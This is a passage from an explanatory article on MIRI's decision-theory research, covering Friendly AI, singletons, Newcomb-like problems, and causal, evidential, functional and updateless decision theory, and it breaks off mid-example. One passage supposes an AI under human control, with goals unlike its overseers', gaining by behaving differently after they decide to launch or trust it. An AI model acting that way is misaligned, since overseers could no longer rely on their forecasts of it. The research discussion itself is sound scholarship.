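# Why alignment research aimed at a single superintelligence kept running into multi-agent problems

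## What was the program trying to build, and what counts as a multi-agent problem?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. For most of its history it worked on the problem now known as alignment, which is how to build an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. Its early researchers expected one AI to improve itself so fast that no rival could catch up, and they set out to design that AI. Yet their theory of how it should make decisions came to include many other parties, such as beings that predict the AI's choices, copies of the AI, the successors it builds, programs that read its code, and superintelligences (minds far beyond the human level) too distant ever to send it a signal.

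### One AI, far ahead of everyone

The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" is the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence appears and the future stops being predictable. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry lists Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky as founders; other histories list Yudkowsky as the founder and the Atkinses as his funders. In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, bought the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to give up its name. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013 and said it suited a shift towards technical research.

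The plan is much older. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes it at nearly book length. A Friendly AI benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. It starts as a "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own code. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and Yudkowsky thought it would most likely improve very rapidly. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and acquires nanotechnology (control of matter at the molecular scale) as quickly as physics permits, which gives it, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

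Some of this was engineering caution. A bridge designer assumes heavier traffic than anyone forecasts, and Yudkowsky wanted the same margin in AI. He argued that while a cautious futurist would assume an AI has to live within the human economy and cooperate with people to survive, a cautious designer should assume it has its own nanotechnology and an overwhelming advantage, and so should not expect game-theoretical considerations to apply. This is a reason not to rely on trade, deterrence or mutual need to keep the AI well behaved, but it does not show that game theory will never apply to the AI.

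The book even lists a "monolithic, singleton AI" among the assumptions that are too comfortable for a designer to rely on. The safer assumption is that there will be many AIs with different goals, perhaps with their own society or evolution, and that any one of these AIs could do severe damage. So Yudkowsky treated a single AI as the default case and many AIs as a harder case that a sound design should also handle.

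Yudkowsky expected the first Friendly superintelligence to become, or to build, a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would leave people free but make it physically impossible to harm anyone against their will. He compared this with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where humanity lives in many independent communities that run on computers. If each new superintelligence founded its own community, Yudkowsky argued, one of them would eventually be an aggressor and take over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Impregnable defences would create a worse problem, because nobody could rescue the victims of a community whose rulers created minds in order to torture them. The single system was therefore both a forecast about who would win a race and Yudkowsky's answer to a multi-agent problem. The answer was provisional, since he held that a Friendly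 AI should choose several independent civilisations if the facts turned out to favour them.

### What the AI was supposed to want

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for this AI. In its opening example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is therefore for box B, even though he chose A. Extrapolating a volition extends this correction by asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish to be. The AI would act where humankind's extrapolated wishes cohere. This leaves open how one goal can represent billions of people.

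Yudkowsky meant this as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure rather than a final constitution. It would first be used to find out which procedure people would prefer to it, and it could then rewrite itself or be replaced entirely. He noted in the essay that it was already obsolete, because he had conflated the starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in.

The plan also had a deadline, because the institute would have to solve the technical problems and start its AI before anyone else threw together a system that could only improve itself. Other parties therefore mattered a great deal until the launch. After it, Yudkowsky did not even count humanity and its AI as two parties. He wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the collective volition was the same function that would make decisions about the AI's own code, not an external thing that an independent AI tries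 to satisfy.

### The singleton

The standard word for a world under such an AI is "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone follows and that enforces itself. One way to create a singleton is to gain a decisive lead in AI and use it to stop others from catching up, which is the route in the institute's plan.

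The definition covers only who decides at the top, so the deciding body can be divided internally. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Yudkowsky therefore joined two separate claims when he put "monolithic" and "singleton" side by side in 2001.

A singleton, on Bostrom's account, has no rival that can reach it, but it need not be alone in the universe. Many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart for any causal contact. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

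### How an agent chooses

By 2014 the institute had turned the plan into a list of mathematical problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. These questions all concern a single agent. They list decision theory, the study of idealised procedures for making decisions, as one of four topics under reliable design.

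An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on its goals and its beliefs about the world. A *utility function* represents those goals by assigning a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. (In the 2004 plan, the initial dynamic would generate this function, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page.) Outcomes are usually uncertain, so the agent calculates each action's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility u(o) of each possible outcome o by its probability given that action, then adding up the results. It takes the action with the highest expected utility.

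This leaves a choice about which probability to use, and two theories answer differently:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent does a. The value of the act is Σ P(o | a) · u(o).
- Causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(o | do(a)), the probability of the outcome if the agent steps in and brings a about. The value of the act is Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o).

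EDT and CDT usually agree, but they can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. For example, suppose a gene causes both a taste for liquorice and a disease, while liquorice itself is harmless. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people who eat liquorice fall ill, compared with 20 per cent of those who do not. If someone values eating liquorice at 1 and the illness at −100, EDT gives 1 − 80 = −79 for eating and −20 for abstaining, so she abstains. Under CDT, she reasons that eating cannot change her genes, so her chance of illness is the same number p either way. Eating is then worth 1 − 100p and abstaining −100p, so she eats. Most people side with CDT here. Defenders of EDT reply that a person who notices her own craving already has evidence that she may fall ill, and eating adds no further evidence.

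### How two agents choose

A *game* is a situation in which each agent's outcome depends on the other agents' choices as well as its own. A complete description lists the players, the options open to each, and the utility each receives from every combination of choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's utility and the second is the column player's.

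| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by one point in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperation, and the same holds for Column. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, since in every other cell at least one player gains by switching to defection.

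The argument compares Row's options while holding Column's choice fixed. A causal decision theorist accepts this because the players choose separately. If r is the probability that Column cooperates, Row's expected payoff is 2r from cooperating and 1 + 2r from defecting, so defecting is better whatever r is. An evidential decision theorist also considers whether the two choices tend to match. Let q be the probability that Column does the same as Row, whichever Row does. Row's expected payoff is then 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating when q exceeds ¾, even though the payoff matrix is the same.

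The payoffs must also include everything the players care about. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wondered whether several careful AI projects with different moral views would have anything to fight over. He said he did not know, and wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation does follow if each player values the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2, so cooperation dominates, but the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two well-meaning teams that disagree about what is good for people would still score the outcomes differently, and could face the original payoffs again.

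### Three kinds of multi-agent structure

"Multi-agent" covers at least three different structures, and a problem can have one without the others.

The most familiar is *conflict of goals*, in which several choosers want different outcomes, as when two drivers want the same parking space. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Yudkowsky's aggressor among the superintelligences are both examples. Conflict disappears if the parties come to have the same utility function, or if one becomes so strong that the others' choices no longer affect the result.

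*Coordination under shared goals* is the problem of making separate decisions fit together when everyone wants the same thing. For example, two friends agree to meet at the station but forget to say which entrance, and they wait at different ones. If meeting is worth 1 to both and missing each other is worth 0, meeting at either entrance is a Nash equilibrium, so wanting to meet isn't enough to determine which one to choose. They need a message, a convention, or a single decision about where both will go.

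In the third kind, *dependence on a prediction*, the outcome depends on something that models the agent's choice. Suppose a woman lends her brother money only if she expects him to repay it next month. Whether he gets the loan today depends on her prediction of what he would do. Their interests need not conflict, and the predictor need not be an agent. It could be a bank's scoring formula, so some would hesitate to call this a multi-agent problem. It still doesn't fit the simple picture in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, because a prediction affects the outcome before the agent acts.

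The kinds can occur together. A Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who predicts your move well has both conflict and dependence on a prediction.

A singleton by definition avoids one of these, conflict with a rival that could threaten it. But others may still predict what it will do, since a weak party can model a strong one. The 2004 plan already contained an example. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at what the AI was going to bring about and answer yes or no before the programmers let it run. Whether the most powerful agent in the world was started would then depend on a person's forecast of what it would do.

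## Why did designing one self-modifying AI lead to Newcomb's problem?

The AI in the institute's plan could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that makes its decisions, so its designers had to ask which decision procedure it would still be using after it had examined its own and considered replacing it. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* lists among his main concerns a "reflective decision theory" for agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their source code. Wei Dai approached the question from the AI's side in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the LessWrong forum, asking readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that can see its own source code and all its memories and must choose an output.

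A self-modifying AI that used causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among academics, would replace it with another procedure. Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle from the 1960s, shows this with one person making a choice and another agent who is very good at predicting it.

### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A woman may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

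| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only box B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that her utility is simply the money, and let q be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes. EDT treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, so the expected values are:

- only box B: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

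Taking only box B has the higher expected value when 2,000,000q exceeds 1,001,000, or when q exceeds 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss, because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the certain one. At 99 per cent accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both.

CDT treats the contents of box B as fixed, since the agent's choice cannot affect them. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes even against a perfect predictor, and gets $1,000.

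Some dispute that EDT recommends taking one box. The defence of EDT in the liquorice case may apply here too. If she can tell from her own beliefs and desires which way she is leaning, the act adds no evidence about the prediction, so EDT agrees with CDT and recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that some models of rational deliberation work this way, though he calls his proposal modest.

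### A program that would replace itself

Suppose an AI that runs CDT and can edit its own code takes the woman's place. On Monday, the AI learns that a predictor will read its code on Tuesday, then either fill box B or leave it empty, and offer the AI the boxes on Wednesday.

1. On Monday the AI can leave its code alone, or add an exception: in Newcomb's problem, take only box B.
2. If it leaves the code alone, the predictor will read a program that takes both boxes. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the AI can expect $11,000.
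3. If it adds the exception, the predictor will read a program that takes only box B, and the AI can expect $990,000.
4. The edit comes before the reading and affects it causally, so CDT counts the whole difference in favour of the edit. The AI adds the exception.
5. On Wednesday the edited program takes only box B. It leaves behind $1,000 that the old program would have picked up.

Yudkowsky (2010) makes this argument in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would wish to have a different one. Causal decision theory (CDT) is reflectively inconsistent on Newcomb's problem, and the AI concludes this by CDT's own standards, without any change in its goals.

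EDT has the same defect in a puzzle that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas at random, without knowing which. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla, and its drinkers don't receive the million. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream also gets $1,000. In past trials, 90 per cent of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When choosing an ice cream after the soda, an agent using EDT expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla, so she eats chocolate. But if she could bind herself to a flavour before drinking, her choice would be no evidence about the soda. She would then expect $500,000 from chocolate and $501,000 from vanilla, so she would bind herself to vanilla.

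Causal decision theorists accept the steps of the argument about the AI but not the lesson drawn from it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whom Yudkowsky quotes, hold that if a predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website, likewise argues that taking both boxes is rational, even though most people who irrationally take one leave as millionaires. Elsewhere, Schwarz agrees that anyone who can commit in advance to taking one box should do so. He adds that this turns her later self into an automaton that no longer decides anything.

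That is a coherent position about what "rational" means, but it is less help to someone building an AI, who needs to know what code will be running on Wednesday. If the AI turns itself into an automaton on Monday, the designer has to understand how the automaton behaves.

An agent's wish for a different decision procedure does not always count against its present one, though. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that puts a million dollars in a box only for agents who pick the alphabetically first option *because* it comes first in the alphabet. A sensible agent that could edit itself would switch to choosing alphabetically for this problem, but that would not show a flaw in its earlier method. He therefore restricts the test to problems in which the payoff depends on which choice the agent makes, not on the method that produces it. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because anyone who predictably takes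 only box B gets the million, whatever their reason. (Nozick's original version does not quite qualify, since his predictor left the box empty for people who would decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky drops that clause.) CDT is stable on a narrower class of problems, in which payoffs depend only on acts that the agent has already performed.

### What a CDT agent would install

A designer who starts with causal decision theory (CDT) can't rely on the AI to repair it fully. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes son-of-CDT, the procedure that a causal decision theorist would install in place of its own. At the moment of the rewrite, the AI works out which future behaviour has the best causal consequences from then on, and permanently binds itself to behave that way. The new procedure does well whenever the prediction of the AI's behaviour depends causally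 on the rewrite, but no better than CDT when it doesn't.

For example, suppose the AI rewrites itself at ten o'clock and faces the boxes at noon. If the predictor reads the AI's current code at eleven, son-of-CDT takes only box B. But suppose the predictor instead copied the code at nine, and at eleven uses the copy to work out what the AI will do, including how it will edit itself. Nothing the AI does at ten has any causal effect on the copy, so CDT treats the prediction as fixed, and the AI installs a procedure that takes both boxes in this case. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. The AI ends up with about a million dollars less than in the first case, even though the boxes, the amounts on offer and the predictor's accuracy are the same.

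Soares and Fallenstein argue that a blackmailer with a copy of the original code could exploit this gap. Even without a blackmailer, the gap matters for the Last Judge in the 2004 plan, who had to approve the AI before it ran. If the judge based a forecast on the source code, that forecast would predate the AI's first chance to edit anything, so Son-of-CDT would treat it as a fixed fact about the past.

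### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's alternative was timeless decision theory (TDT). A program is a physical process in one machine, but the computation it carries out could also run elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, the predictor simulates an agent called Andy at seven in the morning, and the real Andy chooses at eight. Both runs carry out the same computation, so they return the same answer, just as two working calculators agree on a sum. No signal travels back from eight o'clock to seven. TDT evaluates each possible answer by supposing that both runs return it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes this as choosing as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation.

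Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave this idea a more general form. They say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it, and they count a predictor's accurate model of an agent as computing the agent's decision function. Functional decision theory (FDT) chooses by this rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

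P gives the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. G is a graph with an arrow from each variable to whatever depends on it, including dependence on the results of computations. E[ ] is an expected value, and "argmax" picks the action a with the highest expected value. The FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of this same procedure. The agent sets that variable to each action in turn, follows the arrows to see what else changes, and compares the expected utilities.

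CDT's rule has nearly the same form:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates a choice by setting its physical act, whereas one using functional decision theory (FDT) sets the output of its decision procedure. The CDT agent also updates its probabilities on the observation x, while the FDT agent uses x only to identify which output it is choosing, the one its procedure gives after seeing x.

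In Newcomb's problem, the graph for FDT has arrows from the procedure's output to both the act and the prediction. Setting the output to "only box B" gives a 0.99 probability that box B is full and an expected payoff of $990,000. Setting it to "both" gives a probability of 0.01 and an expected payoff of $11,000, so the agent takes only box B.

FDT arrives at the same numbers as EDT here, but by different reasoning, and the two theories give opposite answers in Newcomb's Soda. The soda does not model anyone's decision, so the graph has no arrow from the procedure's output to the soda, and the FDT agent eats vanilla for the extra $1,000. Under FDT, a correlation matters only if it comes from something that computes or models the choice. So if Newcomb's predictor achieved its 99 per cent accuracy by looking at an inherited trait, without modelling the decision, an FDT agent who knew this would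 take both boxes.

### Supposing that a program does what it does not do

The difficulty is in the instruction to set the output, because a deterministic program given a particular input can logically have only one output. Asking what would happen if it returned something else is like asking what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and the institute's researchers called the missing theory a theory of *logical counterfactuals*.

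Yudkowsky answers that every deterministic agent that deliberates has to imagine worlds that will not occur. An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) does not yet know which of the worlds it imagines is impossible. In Newcomb's problem, however, an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) imagines a world it could already rule out, where its choice differs from a perfect copy's. This explains why imagining such worlds is not foolish, but not what they contain.

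By 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had two attempts to report, and neither satisfied them. One used a graph like the G in FDT's formula. Drawing it requires finding every process in the world that depends on the agent's algorithm, including copies in another programming language and other people's rough models of it. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to do this.

The other attempt replaced the graph with a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof of the form "if the program chooses this option, this outcome follows". It returns the first option for which it finds one. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the procedure to evaluate a program that always outputs Low. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The statement "if this program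 outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is therefore provable, and the search may return Medium as the best choice. This does not happen when the procedure evaluates its own choice, because a proof that it will not take some option would lead it to take that option. But the definition was supposed to identify the best action for any agent, and it fails even for a program this simple.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 formula takes the graph as given. They call working out the graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

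### Is the predictor a player?

Only the chooser in Newcomb's problem has a utility function. In his version, Yudkowsky makes the predictor a superintelligence from another galaxy but never mentions what it wants. Its behavior is just a function from programs to box contents: it puts $1,000,000 in box B if the program takes only box B, and nothing otherwise. The chooser's payoff therefore depends on a prediction, but there is no conflict of goals.

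Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, closely resembles Newcomb's problem. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if she believes he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. He values his life at $1,000,000.

If he would pay, he gets the lift 99 times in 100 and expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If he would not pay, he gets the lift only when the driver misjudges him, and he expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. But once he reaches the city, paying only costs him money, so under CDT he keeps the $1,000. He also keeps it under EDT, because he already knows he is safe and paying is no longer evidence about whether he was rescued. An honest follower of either theory cannot promise to pay, so the driver leaves him in the desert. Under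 FDT, he considers what his decision procedure outputs for the case "I have arrived in the city". The driver's judgement in the desert depended on that output, so he pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the driver wants something. Suppose the trip costs her $100 in fuel and time. Each cell lists the traveller's result first and the driver's second.

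| | Traveller would pay | Traveller would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver gives the lift** | −1,000, 900 | 0, −100 |
| **Driver leaves him** | −1,000,000, 0 | −1,000,000, 0 |

The driver receives $1,000 if the hitchhiker pays, and the lift costs her $100. If she thinks he will pay with probability r, the lift is worth 1,000r − 100 dollars to her, so she offers it when r is above 0.1. If the lift cost her $1,100, she would drive on even if she were certain he would pay. Newcomb's problem specifies no such cost for the predictor.

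As long as the traveller can take the driver's rule as fixed (a lift for anyone she expects to pay $1,000), he can still treat her as part of his surroundings and solve a decision problem. It becomes a game when she chooses her rule based on his. If she knows that he will honour any bargain that leaves him better off than dying, she could ask for $900,000 instead of $1,000. His readiness to pay now affects the price as well as whether he is rescued, and decision theory alone does not tell him which bargains to accept.

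In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein call all Newcomb-like scenarios multi-agent and ask why one should use decision theory on them at all. They answer that they want a procedure that finds the best action in every setting, even where no clear boundary separates the agent from its environment, and that the label is secondary. Other agents entered a theory meant for one because the institute wanted a rule that would work in any situation the AI might face, including those where people can guess what it will do.

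### Will AIs meet such problems?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs will often face Newcomb-like problems, because programs are easier to copy than brains, their behaviour is often easier to predict, and programmers act on predictions of what their systems will do. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they match its expected move, then with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 1.8 to the AI on average and defecting 1.2, but a CDT agent still defects.

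Critics of the programme have denied that any of this is relevant to how dangerous AIs would reason. Its defenders reply that all software design relies on prediction, because a programmer chooses code based on how she expects it to behave. An AI that edits itself, or builds a smaller program to carry out a task, does the same.

The reply doesn't establish enough. Prediction is common in software, but Newcomb's problem also requires that someone's response to the prediction matters to the agent, and that the agent gains by doing something else once that response is settled. A programmer can predict that her sorting program will sort without meeting either condition. Self-editing doesn't guarantee them either. The edit causes the later behaviour, so a CDT agent can see its value, as the AI did on Monday. That case shows that a CDT agent will not remain one, but not that the AI will meet predictions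 it cannot causally affect.

The argument is much stronger for an AI under human control. People decide whether to launch it, and how much to trust it, by forecasting what it will do. An AI whose goals differ from theirs might well gain by behaving differently after they have decided. This is the situation in Parfit's hitchhiker, with the programmers as the driver. We can still only guess how often an AI would be in that position.

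Defenders also argue that Newcomb's problem is worth studying however rarely it occurs. Any AI that plans has to work out what would happen if it acted differently, and the standard account of that reasoning fails on Newcomb's problem. Defenders would rather understand the failure before building the planner. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that FDT is the right fix.

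Critics' second complaint about FDT is that its logical counterfactuals are put in by hand. Defenders answer that FDT applies one formula to every dilemma without adjustment. The formula does stay the same, but the graph changes with each dilemma, and the graph determines the answer. Two FDT agents with different goals and different knowledge will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the graph links their outputs, because each reasons that the other will do as it does. If the graph doesn't link them, each reasons as a CDT agent would, and they defect. CDT also needs a graph, but there are established methods for learning causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they had no such methods for the arrows FDT adds, so someone still has to decide whether two similar but not identical programs count as making the same choice.

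## How does one agent become several players when it is copied or forgets?

One difficulty for FDT is judging whether two similar programs count as making the same choice. This difficulty disappears when the programs are exact copies with the same input. Software is easy to duplicate, so an AI could meet a copy of itself even if no rival had built one. An agent that loses its memory is in much the same position, because it has to act without knowing what it did earlier.

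### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before. They cannot communicate, and both know they are identical.

CDT recommends defecting, as it does against any opponent, so both copies defect and get 1 each. Under EDT, an agent's own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. FDT gives the same values, but its reason is that one computation produces both moves. Under either EDT or FDT, both copies cooperate and get 2 each.

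Whether an agent's copies act as one player or several depends on their inputs as well as their code. If one copy receives the message "you are player 1" and the other receives "you are player 2", they could act differently even though they run the same program.

Whether the copies cooperate also depends on the program's goal. If both copies try to maximize their combined score rather than their own, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and even CDT recommends cooperating. So copying an agent does not by itself create a conflict of goals.

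### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a case of forgetting. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a road with two identical-looking exits. The first leads to a dangerous district, which he values at 0. The second leads home, which he values at 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which he values at 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

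He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he can't tell them apart. If he always leaves the road he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. Let p be his probability of continuing at any exit:

- he takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, for a payoff of 0
- he takes the second with probability p(1 − p), for a payoff of 4
- he passes both with probability p², for a payoff of 1

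His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². It is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, or p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit. Under his plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he reconsiders p here. If he is at the first exit, a new p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p², which is highest at p = 1/3. He now wants to continue half as often as he planned, although he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit. A driver who always reasons this way gets 4(1/3) − 3(1/3)² = 1 on average, instead of the 4/3 he would get from the original plan.

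*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's website, defines dynamic consistency, the principle that seems to fail here. The principle holds if it is rational to choose a plan exactly when it is rational to carry it out at each step.

In his second calculation, however, the driver mistakenly treats his earlier choice as fixed while changing his present one, even though they are the same choice. His 2/5 chance of being at the second exit assumes that he used p = 2/3 at the first. But if he is at the second exit now, he went through this same reasoning at the first and changed p there too.

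The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed a different calculation, in which the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given, at p = 2/3. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, which is 2 more than leaving. At the second, continuing is worth 1, which is 3 less than leaving. He has a 3/5 chance of being at the first exit and a 2/5 chance of being at the second, so the expected gain from continuing, 3/5 × 2 = 1.2, equals the expected loss, 2/5 × 3 = 1.2, and he has no reason to depart from the plan.

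On this account, the driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are two players with one goal, and the plan is an equilibrium between them. This supports the plan only weakly, because the driver is indifferent between leaving and continuing when he reaches an exit, so he has no reason there to prefer 2/3, the probability calculated in the bar, to any other.

### Choosing as if nothing had been observed

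Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) uses only the calculation made in the bar. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm, perhaps in several places. Given an input, the agent considers every place where the world calls it with that input and chooses the output that gives the best run of the whole program, without asking which of those places it is in.

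Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule, now known as UDT 1.0, as follows:

π\*(o) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E<sub>p</sub>( u | π\*(o) = a )

Here o is an observation, which includes the agent's memories, and π\*(o) is what the agent does after that observation. For each available action a, the agent supposes that it responds to o with a and works out the expected utility u using its prior p, the probabilities it held before observing anything. The observation determines which response the agent is choosing but does not change the probabilities.

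FDT's rule also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but FDT and UDT differ in how they work out what would follow if the agent took an action. The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's graphs and hopes instead for something closer to ordinary conditional probability, applied to uncertainty about logic.

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

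Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10. A CDT or EDT agent would have promised to pay before the toss, but refuses after seeing heads. A UDT agent still gives heads and tails equal weight, so it pays.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If an agent's readiness to pay raises its chance of getting the $100 by d, the policy is worth 50d − 5 dollars, so d only has to exceed 10 percentage points. In Dai's own version, the agent risks $100 for $10,000, and d only has to exceed one percentage point.

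This goes further than Parfit's hitchhiker in one respect. The traveller who pays in the city has already had his lift, whereas the agent that pays on heads will never get anything for it. A designer who builds an AI before the toss still has a reason to want one that pays, since it leaves her $45 better off on average. But an agent following the rule also pays if the coin landed before anyone built it, as long as its prior treats the toss as fair. In that case no designer ever stood to gain, and the only reason to pay is that paying has the higher expected value under the prior.

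An agent that ignores an observation when setting probabilities can still use it, by giving a different response to each observation. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it comes out, and earns a score for accuracy. It does best by stating the fraction of red balls left in the urn, just as an agent that updated on every draw would.

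Demski and colleagues combine the two cases. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should disregard them and pay. UDT therefore uses evidence only when the predictor's reasoning takes that evidence into account.

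### Copies that have to choose differently

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in his theory. A predictor copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, they get $10 each. Otherwise they get nothing.

Copy 1, running UDT 1.0, tries to work out what its choice implies about copy 2.

1. Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, B goes with B. Copy 1 expects nothing either way.
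2. Suppose instead that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, B goes with A. Copy 1 expects $10 either way, so it breaks the tie by taking the first option, A.
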